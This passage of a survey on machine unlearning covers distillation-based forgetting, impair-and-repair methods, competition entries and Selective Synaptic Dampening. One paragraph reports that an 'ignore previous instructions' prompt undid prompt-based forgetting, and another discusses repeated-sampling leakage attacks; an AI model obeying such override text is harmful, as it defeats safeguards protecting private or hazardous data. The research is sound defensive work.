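DUET lost six points on retained questions, and the teacher had already lost four of those points. The student reproduces the faults of the instruction, so the wording matters a good deal. Combining three differently worded instructions produced worse forgetting than using the best one alone, with a score of 8.32 on the 100 questions.

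The ablations support the choice of top logits, but the full-vocabulary version provides little evidence about the forget set because it changes only the loss on retained questions. Varying *K* is a more direct test. Setting *K* to 1 lowered retained overlap to 63, and setting it to 5,000 raised the score on the 500 forget questions from about 6 to nearly 10.

In the row for shorter answers, ROUGE-L on the 500 questions fell by 12 points, even though the instruction has nothing to do with Harry Potter. Some of the change in ROUGE-L evidently comes from the style of the answers, but DUET's drop of 34 points is far too large for style to be the main cause.

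Distillation fixes the obvious weakness of a prompt, which is that another prompt can override it. After an instruction to ignore previous instructions, the prompted original model's score on the 500 questions rose from 4.52 to 37.62, while DUET's rose only from 5.98 to 7.27. The effect also carried over to continuing a passage instead of answering a question. Overlap on Harry Potter text fell from 26.5 to 7.1, but overlap on general text also fell, from 65.8 to 55.3.

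On WMDP, a benchmark of hazardous knowledge, DUET cut a 7-billion-weight model's accuracy from 63.7% to 29.4% in biology and from 43.7% to 26.6% in cybersecurity, close to the 25% expected from guessing. Accuracy on MMLU rose slightly, from 58% to about 61%. These results fit the safety goal better than the privacy goal, since nothing in retraining would teach a model to refuse.

### Estimating the retrained model's answer

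Merchant and Levy (2026), in *Divergence Decoding*, aim directly at the retrained model. In place of retraining the large model, they fine-tune two small ones, *p* on data that includes the forget set and *q* on the retain set alone. The difference between the two estimates what the forget set contributed, and they apply it to the large model *P* whenever it chooses a token:

$$\hat{\ell}_Q = \ell_P + \alpha\,(\ell_q - \ell_p) \qquad\text{or equivalently}\qquad \hat{Q} \propto P\left(\frac{q}{p}\right)^{\alpha}$$

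Here *ℓ* stands for a model's logits and *α* for the strength of the correction.

Suppose *P* gives 80% to a name it should forget and 10% to each of two others. The small model that saw the forget set gives the three names 60%, 20% and 20%, and the one that did not gives them 20%, 40% and 40%. With *α* at 1, the weight on the name to be forgotten falls to a third and the other two weights double. After rescaling, the probabilities are 40%, 30% and 30%. The large model's probabilities do not change where the two small models agree.

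This combination works as an unlearning method, but it leaves the large model's weights unchanged and requires three models at run time. Merchant and Levy therefore freeze the combination and use it as a teacher. The student starts from *P*'s weights and learns to match the combined output by minimising a KL divergence on the forget set alone. This stage needs no retained examples, probably because the target differs from the student's own output only where the small models disagree.

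The tests used TOFU, a benchmark of questions about invented authors, with an 8-billion-weight target model and 1-billion-weight helpers. The total score combines forgetting, privacy and usefulness. The retrained model and the three-model teacher both scored 0.78, the distilled student 0.73, and the best earlier methods that change the weights 0.67. On forgetting alone, the student scored 0.51, close to the retrained model's 0.53. The student also matched the retrained model under repeated sampling, where an attacker asks the same question many times hoping that one answer leaks.

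A higher total is not always better. A second version of the three-model system, which blocks the tokens the models disagree on most, scored 0.85, above the retrained model, because its forgetting score was 0.80. For privacy, that is too much forgetting. Merchant and Levy similarly point out that a bank testing a model as if the 2008 crisis had not happened yet needs it to give a recession the same odds people gave it then, not lower ones.

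The main weakness is the method's dependence on the small models. TOFU uses invented authors, so a public model fine-tuned on the retain set has not been trained on anything about the authors to be forgotten. If the forget set were a famous book, the public model used for *q* would probably have been trained on it, and the difference between *q* and *p* would shrink. The small models also need to resemble the target model. When Merchant and Levy took them from other model families, the best total on TOFU was 0.59, below several older methods.

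### Pictures and text together

Models that answer questions about pictures usually have a vision encoder, a language model, and a projector that connects the two. *Robust MLLM Unlearning via Visual Knowledge Distillation* (Wang, Niu and colleagues, 2025) aims to make such a model stop recognising a person's face but still answer written questions about that person. The method freezes the language model and changes only the visual parts.

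Here the teacher helps only with retention. On retained pictures, the student's projector output must stay close to the original model's, which gives the visual parts a direct training signal without passing back through the frozen language model. To forget, the method prunes neurons that are unusually active on the faces to be forgotten, then raises the loss on picture questions about those people.

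With LLaVA-1.5-7B, accuracy on these picture questions fell from 45.8% to 29.8%. Accuracy on written questions about the same people fell from 38.4% to 35.8%. Accuracy on picture questions about other people stayed at 45%, but dropped to 39.1% without the distillation term.

Wang and colleagues then tried to reverse the unlearning by fine-tuning the model for five epochs on a fifth of the forgotten picture data. Accuracy on the forgotten faces rose from 29.3% to 30.6%. For MMUnlearner, a rival method that changes the whole model, it rose from 29.1% to 37.4%. This is encouraging, but the test compares complete methods, so it cannot separate the effects of distillation and pruning.

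Chen, He and colleagues (2026), in *Visual-Noise Guided In-Context Distillation for Multimodal Large Language Model Unlearning*, tried DUET's idea on the same kind of model and found that a prompted model is a weak teacher when the picture still identifies the person. Their strictest instruction reduced overlap with the private answers only from 0.571 to 0.458. They therefore also replaced the teacher's picture with random noise, so its output stayed fluent but it could not identify the person. Training a student on that output, but with the real picture as input, reduced the overlap to 0.200. Overlap with the answers the student should retain fell from 0.496 to 0.441. With a smaller model, Qwen2.5-VL-3B, that retained overlap fell much more, from 0.523 to 0.302.

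### What the better teachers require

| Method | Extra data | Extra models or compute |
|---|---|---|
| SCRUB | The retain set; held-out examples like the forget set for rewinding | Saved weights from each epoch; 5 to 8 times faster than retraining on CIFAR-10, against 17 to 20 for a random teacher |
| Two teachers on LUME | Retained texts | The model from before fine-tuning, or a random generator |
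| DUET | A hundred or so retained questions | A frozen copy of the model and a carefully worded instruction |
| Divergence Decoding, distilled | The retain set, to train the helpers | Two small models, plus training of the student |
| Wang and colleagues | Retained pictures and questions | A copy of the visual parts, about 1 GB of extra memory |
| Chen and colleagues | Retained pictures and questions | A frozen copy of the model, an instruction and noise images |

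For Divergence Decoding, distillation saves compute only if people use the model enough. By Merchant and Levy's formula, with the model sizes above and ten epochs of training, distillation takes less total compute than running all three models once usage passes about 130 tokens for every token in the forget set.

Another option is a teacher trained on retained examples that resemble the forget set, which requires finding those examples and doing the extra training. In every method in the table, though, the student starts from the original model's weights. Training changes the student's outputs, but no term in any of these losses measures whether the old information has left the weights. This is one reason Lee and colleagues distil into a network with fresh weights instead.

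## How does damaging a network and then repairing it remove a class?

Impair-and-repair methods damage a network's weights, then train it on retained data to restore its performance on everything except the forget set. *Fast Yet Effective Machine Unlearning* (Tarun, Chundawat and colleagues, 2021) introduced the standard example, UNSIR (unlearning by selective impair and repair). The same four researchers developed the two-teacher method.

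UNSIR addresses a stricter version of the deletion problem. A company has already erased a person's photographs, as the law may require, and cannot load them again even to unlearn them. Tarun and colleagues call this the zero-glance setting. The method may use only the trained network, the label of the class to be forgotten and some retained data. It has three steps:

1. Freeze the network's weights. Start from images of random noise and adjust their pixels, over about 40 steps, until the network is as wrong as possible if the right answer is the forget class.
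2. Impair: unfreeze the weights and train for one epoch on the noise images, labelled as the forget class, mixed with retained pictures under their true labels.
3. Repair: train for one more epoch on the retained pictures alone.

On CIFAR-10, the learning rate was 0.02 for the impair step and 0.01 for the repair step. The retained data consisted of 1,000 images from each remaining class, a fifth of those available. To forget several classes at once, the method makes separate noise for each class but runs the impair and repair steps only once.

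### Why noise can stand in for the missing pictures

The first step solves

$$\min_N\; \big[-\ell(f(N), y_f) + \lambda\,\lVert N\rVert_2\big]$$

where *N* is the noise image, *f* the frozen network, *y_f* the label of the forget class and *ℓ* the classification loss. The minus sign means that reducing the total increases the loss. If the network ends up giving the forget class a probability of 0.001 on the noise, the loss is −ln 0.001, or about 6.9. On a real picture that it recognises with 90% confidence, the loss is about 0.1. The slope on the class's logit is roughly ten times as steep for the noise, so each noise image changes the weights much more than a real picture would.

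A classifier with only two pixels and no hidden layers shows how this could cause forgetting. Suppose it scores "aeroplane" with the weights (2, −1), so a picture with pixels (1, 0) scores 2. Noise chosen to get a low aeroplane score might be (−2, 1), which scores −5. Training the classifier to label that noise "aeroplane" adds a multiple of the noise to the weights. A multiple of 0.5 gives (1, −0.5), and the real picture's score drops from 2 to 1. The noise is derived from the classifier's weights, so the method needs no photograph of an aeroplane. A deep network is far from linear, and Tarun and colleagues offer this kind of reasoning as an intuition, without a proof.

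The second term of the formula penalises large pixel values, with *λ* set to 0.1. Without the penalty, the optimiser could keep raising the loss by making the pixels more extreme, and the network might then learn in the impair step to associate extreme values with the forget class. The evidence that the penalty helps is weak. Without it, ResNet18 still forgot the class completely, and its retained accuracy was 67.03% instead of 71.06%. But another run in the same paper, with the usual penalty and the same amount of retained data, had a retained accuracy of 67.05%. In AllCNN the penalty made no difference.

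### Results on CIFAR-10

In the first test, Tarun and colleagues removed one class, aeroplanes, from ResNet18. They measured relearn time by training each network on 500 random pictures from the full training set per epoch until it matched the original model's accuracy on aeroplanes.

| Model | Forget accuracy | Retained accuracy | Relearn time (epochs) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 81.01 | 77.86 | – |
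| Retrained | 0 | 78.32 | 77 |
| Fine-tuning on the retain set | 24.55 | 78.11 | 8 |
| Gradient ascent | 7.44 | 66.67 | 54 |
| UNSIR | 0 | 71.06 | 90 |

UNSIR was the only one of the three unlearning methods to reach zero, and it lowered retained accuracy by about seven points. Later papers that use it as a baseline report quite different drops. The network it produced also took longer to relearn aeroplanes than one that had never been trained on them. That may reflect general damage as well as thorough removal, since relearning also took more than 100 epochs after gradient ascent on seven classes had cut retained accuracy to 32%.

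The repair step is essential to this result. Fisher forgetting, an earlier method from Golatkar and colleagues, adds noise directly to the weights and has no repair step. It also reduced accuracy on the forget data to zero in this test, but accuracy on the retained data fell to 10.85%, barely above guessing.

Comparison with retraining doesn't support Tarun and colleagues' claim that repair becomes more effective as the number of forgotten classes grows. The gap between UNSIR and retraining was 7.3 points for one forgotten class and 8.5 points for seven. When they removed seven of the ten classes, retained accuracy rose from 79.36% to 82.86%, but telling three classes apart is easier than telling ten apart, and the retrained model reached 91.39%.

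Results were better on CIFAR-100 with a ResNet18 pretrained on ImageNet. Accuracy on the forgotten class fell from 83% to 0%, while accuracy on the retained classes fell only from 78.68% to 75.36%. The impair step used a learning rate of 0.01 for the last layer and 0.0001 for the other layers. Most of the change probably happened in the last layer, so it is unclear how much information about the forgotten class remained in the earlier layers.

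The unlearned network spread its guesses for the forgotten class over the remaining classes, much as the retrained model did, rather than favoring one wrong answer. This makes the Streisand effect less of a worry. But its weights ended up farther from the retrained model's than the original weights were. In ResNet18, the distance was 185 for the unlearned network and 82 for the original. Tarun and colleagues conclude that the retrained model is only one of many networks that could count as successfully unlearned. Distance between weights is also a poor measure, because two networks can compute the same function with their neurons in a different order.

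### What the two training steps contribute

The paper's own ablations suggest that the impair and repair steps have different effects from those their names imply, which are that the noise removes the class and the retained data then repairs the side effects. All the runs below removed the aeroplane class from ResNet18, with a repair rate of 0.01.

| Setting | Forget accuracy after impair | Retained accuracy after impair | Forget accuracy after repair | Retained accuracy after repair |
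|---|---|---|---|---|
| Impair rate 0.1 | 1.70 | 24.17 | 0 | 41.07 |
| Impair rate 0.01 | 1.10 | 68.28 | 0 | 71.47 |
| Impair rate 0.001 | 72.06 | 77.75 | 0.80 | 69.45 |
| 50 retained pictures per class | 43.43 | 13.95 | 0.89 | 34.81 |
| 500 per class | 0.29 | 51.05 | 0 | 64.45 |
| 3,000 per class | 0.09 | 72.25 | 0 | 74.03 |

At an impair rate of 0.001, the noise had little effect, and the network still recognised 72% of aeroplanes. One epoch of repair then cut this to 0.80% and lowered retained accuracy by eight points. In this run, the repair step caused nearly all of the forgetting and all of the loss in retained accuracy. Training at a fairly high rate on data without aeroplanes was apparently enough to remove the class, which makes this version of the method hard to distinguish from aggressive fine-tuning.

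With only 50 retained pictures per class, accuracy on the retained classes fell to 14%, yet the network still recognised 43% of aeroplanes. This is probably because the noise is labelled "aeroplane", so the network learned to give that answer too often. The retained pictures therefore seem to make the damage selective. None of the ablations replaces the optimised noise with random noise, so they cannot show how much optimising the noise helps.

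A lower repair rate can also recover more accuracy on the retained classes. In AllCNN, lowering the rate from 0.01 to 0.001 raised this accuracy from 73.62% to 80.90% at the end of repair, while accuracy on the forgotten class rose only from 0% to 0.3%. In ResNet18, the same change made almost no difference.

### Faces

Tarun and colleagues also tested networks that identify 100 people from photographs. Faces resemble each other more than the CIFAR-10 classes do, and the results were less clean. When a vision transformer had to forget one person, forget accuracy fell from 74.22% to 4.81%, and retained accuracy fell from 91.53% to 82.90%. Forget accuracy was still 26% with 20 people to forget and 25.1% with 40, whereas a retrained model scored zero in every case. The learning rate for the impair step was 0.0001, 200 times lower than on CIFAR-10, and may have been too low to overwrite so many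 identities.

With ResNet18 and one person, they followed the network through the stages and tried two longer schedules. In the paper's ablation table, the row for the original network gives 80.63% as forget accuracy and 94% as retained accuracy. The main results table has these figures the other way round, and that must be the right order, because the later retained accuracies match the main table only if the starting point was 80.63%. The corrected sequence is:

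| Stage | Forget accuracy | Retained accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 94 | 80.63 |
| After one impair step | 2 | 53 |
| After one repair step | 3 | 72.79 |
| After two impair steps in a row | 0 | 49.05 |
| After two impair steps and one repair step | 3 | 72.50 |
| After two full cycles of impair and repair | 0 | 70.86 |

The first impair step lowered retained accuracy by 28 points, and the repair step recovered about 20 of them. Impairing twice in a row brought forget accuracy to zero, but it rose to 3% after repair, even though the repair data contained no pictures of that person. The rise could be chance, or the damage could have left something behind that the repair step restored. A second full cycle brought forget accuracy back to zero and lowered retained accuracy by about two more points.

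### The price of speed

On CIFAR-10 with ResNet18, making the noise took 1.1 seconds, the impair step 1.7 and the repair step 1.1. The total is under 4 seconds, compared with 617 for retraining. Tarun and colleagues acknowledge that the method loses some accuracy in exchange for this speed.

They list other limits too. Like the other approximate methods, UNSIR comes with no guarantee, and they did not consider attackers who know how it works. It also can't remove a random selection of pictures or part of a class, because the noise represents a label that retained pictures share with the forget set. Tailoring the noise to particular pictures would require access to them, which the zero-glance setting rules out.

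### Erase and repair in the NeurIPS competition

Later researchers kept the two phases but mostly dropped the noise images, which let them handle forget sets that are not whole classes. Triantafillou, Kairouz and colleagues (2024) report in *Are we making progress in unlearning?* on a 2023 competition that drew 1,121 teams and ran alongside NeurIPS, a machine learning conference. The network, a ResNet18, estimated people's age group from photographs of their faces. Each entry had to remove the influence of a group of people who made up about 2% of the training data in roughly a fifth of the time retraining would take.

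The scoring compared hundreds of unlearned networks with hundreds of retrained ones. For each forgotten picture, a set of simple attacks looked at a network's confidence in the right answer and tried to tell which kind of network had produced it. The error rates of the best attack give an estimate of *ε*, the number that measures how far unlearning is from retraining. The forgetting score is then

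$$F = \frac{1}{N_f}\sum_{i=1}^{N_f} \frac{2}{2^{\,n(\varepsilon_i)}}, \qquad n(\varepsilon) = \left\lfloor \frac{\varepsilon}{0.5} \right\rfloor$$

where *N_f* is the number of forgotten pictures. If the best attack is wrong half the time in both directions, *ε* is zero and the picture earns 2 points. If it is wrong only a fifth of the time, *ε* is about ln(0.8/0.2), or 1.39, and the picture earns half a point. The final score multiplies *F* by the network's accuracy on retained data and on test data, each as a fraction of the retrained model's.

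Most of the entries consisted of an erasing phase and a repair phase. Five of the best were:

| Entry | Erasing phase | Repair phase |
|---|---|---|
| Fanchuan | Pushes predictions on the forget set towards an even split, then contrasts them with predictions on retained pictures | Trains on retained pictures after each contrasting round |
| Kookmin | Resets the 30% of convolutional weights with the smallest gradients | Trains on retained pictures, changing the other convolutional weights at a tenth of the rate |
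| Seif | Adds random noise to the convolutional weights | Trains on retained pictures |
| Sebastian | Resets the 99% of weights closest to zero | Trains on retained pictures and keeps the network about as uncertain as the original |
| Amnesiacs | Resets the first and last layers | Distils from the original model, then also trains on retained pictures |

Seif, Sebastian and Amnesiacs don't use the forget set. They destroy part of the network without regard to what that part has learned, then rebuild it using other data. This amounts to partial retraining from a better starting point than random weights.

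Sebastian took this furthest, discarding 99% of the weights. It had the best forgetting score of all the methods compared but lost the most when the final score took accuracy into account, as Triantafillou and colleagues expected after so much pruning. Sebastian was also by far the best method on a second dataset, of handwritten characters, when every method kept its original settings. Fanchuan did not transfer to that dataset, and a small search found no settings that worked for it.

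Several competition entries beat established methods, including SCRUB and random relabelling. The comparison favours the entries because the teams had spent weeks improving their score on this measure, while the established methods were tuned by searching over a few settings. On the second dataset, random relabelling followed by a repair phase beat some of the top entries.

Triantafillou and colleagues also combined one entry's erasing phase with another's repair phase. Seif's repair, which takes larger steps on batches with many pictures from the most common age group, slightly improved Kookmin but made Fanchuan worse. They did not retune anything after the swap, so the test shows only that the phases are not freely interchangeable. Fanchuan's alternation between erasing and repairing may make it more sensitive to uneven step sizes.

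### Choosing which weights to reset

Resetting weights indiscriminately also destroys retained knowledge, so more recent methods try to find the weights that matter to the forget set. *Learning with Unlearning* (Vahedifar, Bozorgtabar and Zhang, 2026) scores each weight separately by how strongly changing it affects the loss on the retain set and the loss on the forget set. The method resets weights that matter only to the forget set to new random values. It moves weights that matter to both sets in the direction that raises the loss on the forget set, after removing the part of that movement that would, to a first approximation, change the loss on the retain set.

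Repair then uses distillation, with the network from before the edit as the teacher. To keep the teacher from passing on the forgotten class, the method sets that class's probability to zero in the teacher's output and rescales the rest. If the teacher gives 60% to the forgotten class, 30% to a second and 10% to a third, the student's target is 0%, 75% and 25%. This step uses only retained pictures. Vahedifar and colleagues point out that zeroing the class removes it from the targets but leaves its influence, since the teacher's relative probabilities for the other classes still reflect training on the forgotten data.

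By these scores, only 0.06% of the weights served the forget set alone, so the reset changes very little and most of the removal depends on the shared weights. Any method of this kind faces this difficulty. This one did poorly on sub-classes, which rely on almost the same weights as the rest of their class. On CIFAR-100, ResNet18 still recognised 74.3% of the sub-class after unlearning, compared with 24.0% for the retrained model.

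Cheng and colleagues instead split the retained examples by how closely they resemble the forget set. The first phase raises the loss on the forget set while protecting the less similar examples, and the second repairs the damage to the more similar ones.

*Rethinking Federated Unlearning via the Lens of Memorization* (Wei, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes FedMemPrune, a method for removing the influence of one participant's data after federated learning. In federated learning, several participants train a shared network on their own private data and send only weight updates to a central server. When one participant withdraws, FedMemPrune collects updates from the others, resets the weights that those updates change least, and continues training without the participant who left. The idea is that general knowledge sits in weights that everyone's data keeps adjusting, while details memorised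 from one participant collect in weights that the others hardly use. This needn't contradict the 0.06% figure, because FedMemPrune resets a large share of the network without checking whether each weight matters to the forget set.

To test it, they ranked the departing participant's examples by memorisation, meaning how much likelier the network was to classify an example correctly if it had trained on that participant's data. These are results for ten participants with evenly divided CIFAR-100 data:

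| Model | Accuracy on the most memorised 5% | Accuracy on all the participant's data | Test accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Retrained | 23.20 | 81.37 | 62.29 |
| FedMemPrune | 30.80 | 80.80 | 63.33 |
| Six other federated methods | 47.47 to 60.67 | 78.89 to 83.22 | 52.56 to 58.55 |

Every method's overall accuracy on the forget set is close to the retrained model's. On the most memorised examples, FedMemPrune came much closer to the retrained model than the other six methods, which got at least about twice as many right as the retrained model did.

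The share of weights to reset is the main setting. With no reset, continued training on the remaining participants' data left the memorised examples largely intact. Resetting 40% of the weights gave results close to those of retraining, in about half the time. At 60% and above, the network could forget too much, and its behaviour and recovery time moved towards those of training from scratch.

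## How does pruning or shrinking individual weights remove a class?

Resetting weights to random values damages a network, so methods that do it need a repair phase. A method that could find the weights that mainly serve the forget set could delete or shrink them and skip the repair. Selective Synaptic Dampening, from Foster and colleagues, attempts this by scoring every weight and shrinking those that matter much more for the forget set than for the training data as a whole. It does no further training.

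The method assumes that such weights exist. Foster and colleagues support this by citing research showing that networks memorise particular training examples and that weights in later layers specialise in particular features. Vahedifar and colleagues scored the weights and found that almost none served the forget set alone, but dampening uses a looser test and changes more weights.

### Measuring how much a weight matters

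The score is the diagonal Fisher information. For weight *θ_i* and dataset *D*, it is

$$F_i(D) = \frac{1}{|D|}\sum_{(x,y)\in D}\left(\frac{\partial \ln p(y\mid x;\theta)}{\partial \theta_i}\right)^2$$

where *p* is the probability that the network gives to the correct label. This is the average squared gradient. It measures how strongly a small change in the weight would alter the network's confidence in the right answers. Squaring prevents a rise on one example from cancelling a fall on another.

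The squared gradient also stands in for curvature. At the end of training the loss is near a minimum, so its slope is close to zero. A small change *δ* in the weights then raises the loss by roughly

$$\Delta L \approx \tfrac{1}{2}\sum_i\sum_j F_{ij}\,\delta_i\,\delta_j$$

where *F_ij* is the average product of the gradients for weights *i* and *j*. The diagonal approximation keeps only the terms where *i* equals *j*. For a network with 11 million weights, the full matrix would have more than 120 trillion entries.

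The diagonal approximation omits the terms that describe how weights act together. Suppose an output depends only on the sum of two weights, each with gradient *g*. Lowering both by *δ* raises the loss by 2*g*²*δ*², while raising one and lowering the other by *δ* leaves it unchanged. The diagonal approximation predicts a rise of *g*²*δ*² in both cases. These errors can accumulate when a method changes many weights at once. Golatkar and colleagues found the diagonal too crude for calculating a full correction to the weights, but good enough for deciding how much noise to add to each.

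The score also depends on how well the network has learned each picture. If it gives the right label a probability of 90%, the gradient on that label's logit has size 0.1, and its square is 0.01. At 99%, the square is 0.0001. A few pictures whose right label gets a lower probability can therefore contribute most of a weight's score.

### From deletion to dampening

The simplest rule would be to delete every weight whose importance on the forget set is above zero. Most weights probably meet that condition, and many also matter for the retained data, so deleting them all would erase the class and nearly everything else the network learned.

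A stricter rule deletes a weight only if

$$F_i(D_f) > \alpha\,F_i(D)$$

where *α* sets how specialised the weight must be. Foster and colleagues object that this treats a weight just above the threshold exactly like one far above it. Their final method keeps the threshold but multiplies each selected weight by a shrink factor instead of zero:

$$\beta_i = \min\!\left(\frac{\lambda\,F_i(D)}{F_i(D_f)},\; 1\right)$$

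The setting *λ* scales how much of the weight remains. With *α* = 10 and *λ* = 1, a weight whose overall importance is 2 has a threshold of 20. If the weight is 0.8 and its importance on the forget set is 30, the rule multiplies it by 2/30, which leaves about 0.05. If its importance on the forget set were 15, it would stay at 0.8.

The shrinking is less gradual than the formula suggests. Every selected weight has *F_i(D)*/*F_i(D_f)* below 1/*α*, so its shrink factor must be below *λ*/*α*. The limits for the published settings are:

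| Task | α | λ | Most that a selected weight can keep |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet18, all CIFAR tasks | 10 | 1 | 10% |
| Vision transformer, whole classes | 5 | 1 | 20% |
| Vision transformer, sub-classes | 25 | 1 | 4% |
| ResNet18, faces | 50 | 0.1 | 0.2% |

With the ResNet18 settings for CIFAR, a weight that is 9.9 times as important for the forget set keeps its full value, while one that is 10.1 times as important keeps less than a tenth. The shrink factor would fall smoothly from 1 only if *λ* equalled *α*. Dampening at these settings is close to pruning, so the objection to the all-or-nothing rule applies to the final method too. The published tables include no run that deletes the same weights outright.

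### The threshold and the size of the forget set

Foster and colleagues compare each weight's importance on the forget set with its importance on all the training data, including the forget set. Comparing with the retain set would fit the aim better, but every new deletion request would then require another pass over the retained data. With the full dataset, the owner needs to compute the scores only once and can then discard the data, keeping one number per weight. They argue that scores for the full dataset and the retain set are nearly identical because the forget set is usually small.

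That holds for most weights but not for the specialised ones that the rule selects. If the forget set makes up a share *r* of the data, then

$$F_i(D) = r\,F_i(D_f) + (1-r)\,F_i(D_r) \;\geq\; r\,F_i(D_f)$$

so a weight can be at most 1/*r* times as important for the forget set as for the whole. When the forget set is one class of 100, the limit is 100, and a threshold of 10 against the full data corresponds to 11 against the retain set. When it is one class of 20, the limit is 20, and the same threshold corresponds to 19. With one class of ten, the limit is 10, so the rule with *α* = 10 would select nothing. Foster and colleagues tested CIFAR-10 only with random pictures, where this problem does not arise.

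Very small forget sets have the opposite problem. For 100 pictures out of 50,000, the limit is 500, so a threshold of 10 is lenient. This may explain why removing 100 random CIFAR-10 pictures from ResNet18 lowered retained accuracy by two points on average, with a standard deviation of 3.4 points. *On the Limits of Observability for Evaluating Coverage in Machine Unlearning* (2026) uses *α* = 10 and *λ* = 1 to remove single records, where the limit is the size of the whole dataset. The same *α* can therefore be much stricter in one task than in another.

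### Comparison with Fisher forgetting

Fisher forgetting, Golatkar and colleagues' noise-based method, uses Fisher information to set the amount of noise for each weight. Noise of variance *s* on a weight raises the retained loss by about ½*bs*, where *b* is the weight's importance on the retain set. It also hides the difference between the original and retrained models, and the trace that remains is proportional to 1/*s*. Minimising the sum of the two costs gives

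$$\theta_i' = \theta_i + c\,F_i(D_r)^{-1/4}\,n_i$$

where *n_i* is standard random noise and *c* sets the overall strength. The fourth root makes the method only weakly selective. A weight that matters 16 times less for the retained data gets twice as much noise, and for ten times as much it would have to matter 10,000 times less. Every weight in the network changes. Dampening changed 1.7% of them, roughly 190,000, to remove rockets from a 100-class ResNet18.

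| Forget set (ResNet18) | Retained accuracy: retrained | Fisher forgetting | dampening | Seconds: retrained | Fisher forgetting | dampening |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rockets, one of 100 classes | 72.83 | 1.18 | 74.54 | 1,805 | 28,744 | 120 |
| One of 20 broad classes | 82.11 | 5.76 | 82.97 | 441 | 5,871 | 122 |
| 100 random CIFAR-10 images | 91.45 | 12.74 | 88.68 | 308 | 3,225 | 121 |

Both methods brought forget accuracy to zero in the first two rows. Fisher forgetting took eight hours on rockets, about 16 times as long as retraining. The times include about 110 seconds to load the model and compute the evaluation scores, so dampening itself took around ten seconds. In a separate timing test, Foster and colleagues found that computing the full-data importance scores, which they can store and reuse, took 84% of dampening's own time.

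The accuracy comparison is not entirely fair, because the noise was evidently far too strong for that network. Its retained accuracy of 1.18% is about what guessing among 100 classes would give. When Golatkar and colleagues removed a class from CIFAR-10, the error on the retained data rose only from zero to 2.6%. They had pretrained their network on CIFAR-100 and only fine-tuned it on CIFAR-10, which helps keep the original and retrained models close together, as the method requires.

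Jia, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *Model Sparsity Can Simplify Machine Unlearning*, also got a good result from Fisher forgetting, with 99.45% retained accuracy after removing a CIFAR-10 class. Their version deletes the class's output from the final layer as well, and they note that the method needs careful tuning for every combination of data and model. Fisher forgetting took 39 minutes and retraining took 43, which supports the complaint about speed.

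### How reliable are the settings?

Foster and colleagues chose *α* and *λ* with 50 runs of an automatic search on only two forget sets, rockets and the broad vehicle class that contains them. They used *α* = 10 and *λ* = 1 for every CIFAR task with ResNet18, and changed the values for faces because the classes resemble each other more.

These settings failed on some other classes. Removing the baby class from the 100-class ResNet18 cut retained accuracy from 76% to 44%. Raising *α* to 20 brought it back to 73%, with forget accuracy still at zero. Dampening was too weak in the vision transformer, which still recognised 37% of lamps and 54% of electrical devices after unlearning and probably needed a lower *α*. The owner can correct such failures only by keeping some data to test on, which reduces the advantage of a method that lets them discard the training set.

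A suitable setting is even harder to find for sub-classes, where accuracy on the forgotten images should stay above zero. When babies were the forgotten sub-class of "people", the dampened ResNet18 recognised 9% of them and the retrained model 80%. With *α* set to 25, the dampened vision transformer recognised 94% and the retrained model 93%. The rule does not use the retrained model's accuracy, so a close match depends on the choice of *α*.

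In *FiCABU*, Cho, Choi and colleagues (2025) tested the same settings on a wider range of classes in the 20-class version of CIFAR-100. They considered only classes on which dampening reduced forget accuracy to the level of guessing. Removing rockets from ResNet18 lowered retained accuracy from 96.95% to 96.14%, while removing each of the other classes, apart from mushrooms, lowered it to 92.28% on average. Rockets, which Foster and colleagues had used for tuning, therefore make dampening look less damaging than it typically is.

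Cho and colleagues blame using one *α* and one *λ* for every layer. They found that most of the selected weights are in later layers, where features are more specific to particular classes. Their method multiplies both settings by a factor that is small near the output and large near the input, so it edits later layers more heavily and earlier layers less. The ratio *λ*/*α* stays the same, and so does the upper limit on the fraction of its original value that a selected weight keeps. They report better retained accuracy than with uniform dampening.

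They also process the layers from the output backwards and stop once forget accuracy falls to the level of guessing. With the uniform settings, this raised average retained accuracy from 92.28% to 93.07% and used about an eighth of the computation. On faces it used less than a thousandth, which suggests that editing the layers nearest the output was enough. However, editing only those layers leaves most of the network unchanged.

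The result of dampening also depends on the network it starts from. Foster and colleagues report results to "±0.00" because the method always turns the same original model into the same unlearned one. In *On the importance of multiple training seeds for evaluating machine unlearning*, Lanyon, Finke and colleagues (2025) trained 75 networks that differed only in their random starting points and ran dampening on each. The average variance across these networks corresponds to a standard deviation of about 10 points in retained accuracy and 21 points in forget accuracy. They estimate that measuring average retained accuracy to within half a point would take about 1,400 separately trained networks.

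They also found an error in the published code that biased the importance scores and made supposedly identical runs differ. The figures above come from their corrected version. With the original code, forget accuracy was much steadier, but retained accuracy varied even more. Foster and colleagues tuned *α* and *λ* on the uncorrected scores, so those values may not suit the corrected ones.

### Dampening without labels

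Foster, Schoepf and Brintrup (2024), in *Loss-Free Machine Unlearning*, adapted the method to forget sets without labels, such as a catalogue of copyrighted pictures that may or may not have been in the training data. Fisher information requires the correct label, because it uses the gradient of the loss. The new score measures how much the network's output changes:

$$\Omega_i(D) = \frac{1}{|D|}\sum_{x\in D}\left|\frac{\partial\,\lVert f(x;\theta)\rVert_2^2}{\partial\theta_i}\right|$$

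Here *f(x; θ)* is the list of numbers the network outputs for picture *x*, and the double bars with the exponent mean the sum of their squares. Taking the gradient of this one sum takes less computation than taking a separate gradient for each output. The threshold and the shrink factor stay the same, except that *Ω* replaces *F*.

On rockets in the 100-class ResNet18, retained accuracy was 75.67%, a point higher than with Fisher information, and forget accuracy was zero. A test of different thresholds, with *λ* fixed at 1, shows how the method fails at each extreme:

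| α | Retained accuracy | Forget accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 16.87 | 0.00 |
| 5 | 74.72 | 0.00 |
| 10 | 75.67 | 0.00 |
| 25 | 76.10 | 0.00 |
| 50 | 76.32 | 71.88 |

The choice of threshold hardly matters between 5 and 25. At 50, too few weights pass it, which fits the upper limit of 100 for a class that makes up 1% of the data. The shrinking is gradual only in the top row, where *α* equals *λ*, so a weight just over the threshold keeps nearly its full value. That setting ruined the network. The method seems to work because it leaves most weights untouched, and proportional shrinking contributes much less.

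Lanyon and colleagues found this variant far more stable. With the corrected code, retained accuracy had a standard deviation of about a quarter of a point across starting networks, and forget accuracy did not vary. The difference may arise because the loss gradient is nearly zero on pictures the network has learned well, so small differences between networks can change the Fisher scores greatly. If *f* means the raw scores before conversion to probabilities, the gradient of their squared size need not be close to zero on those pictures.

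### Making the network sparse first

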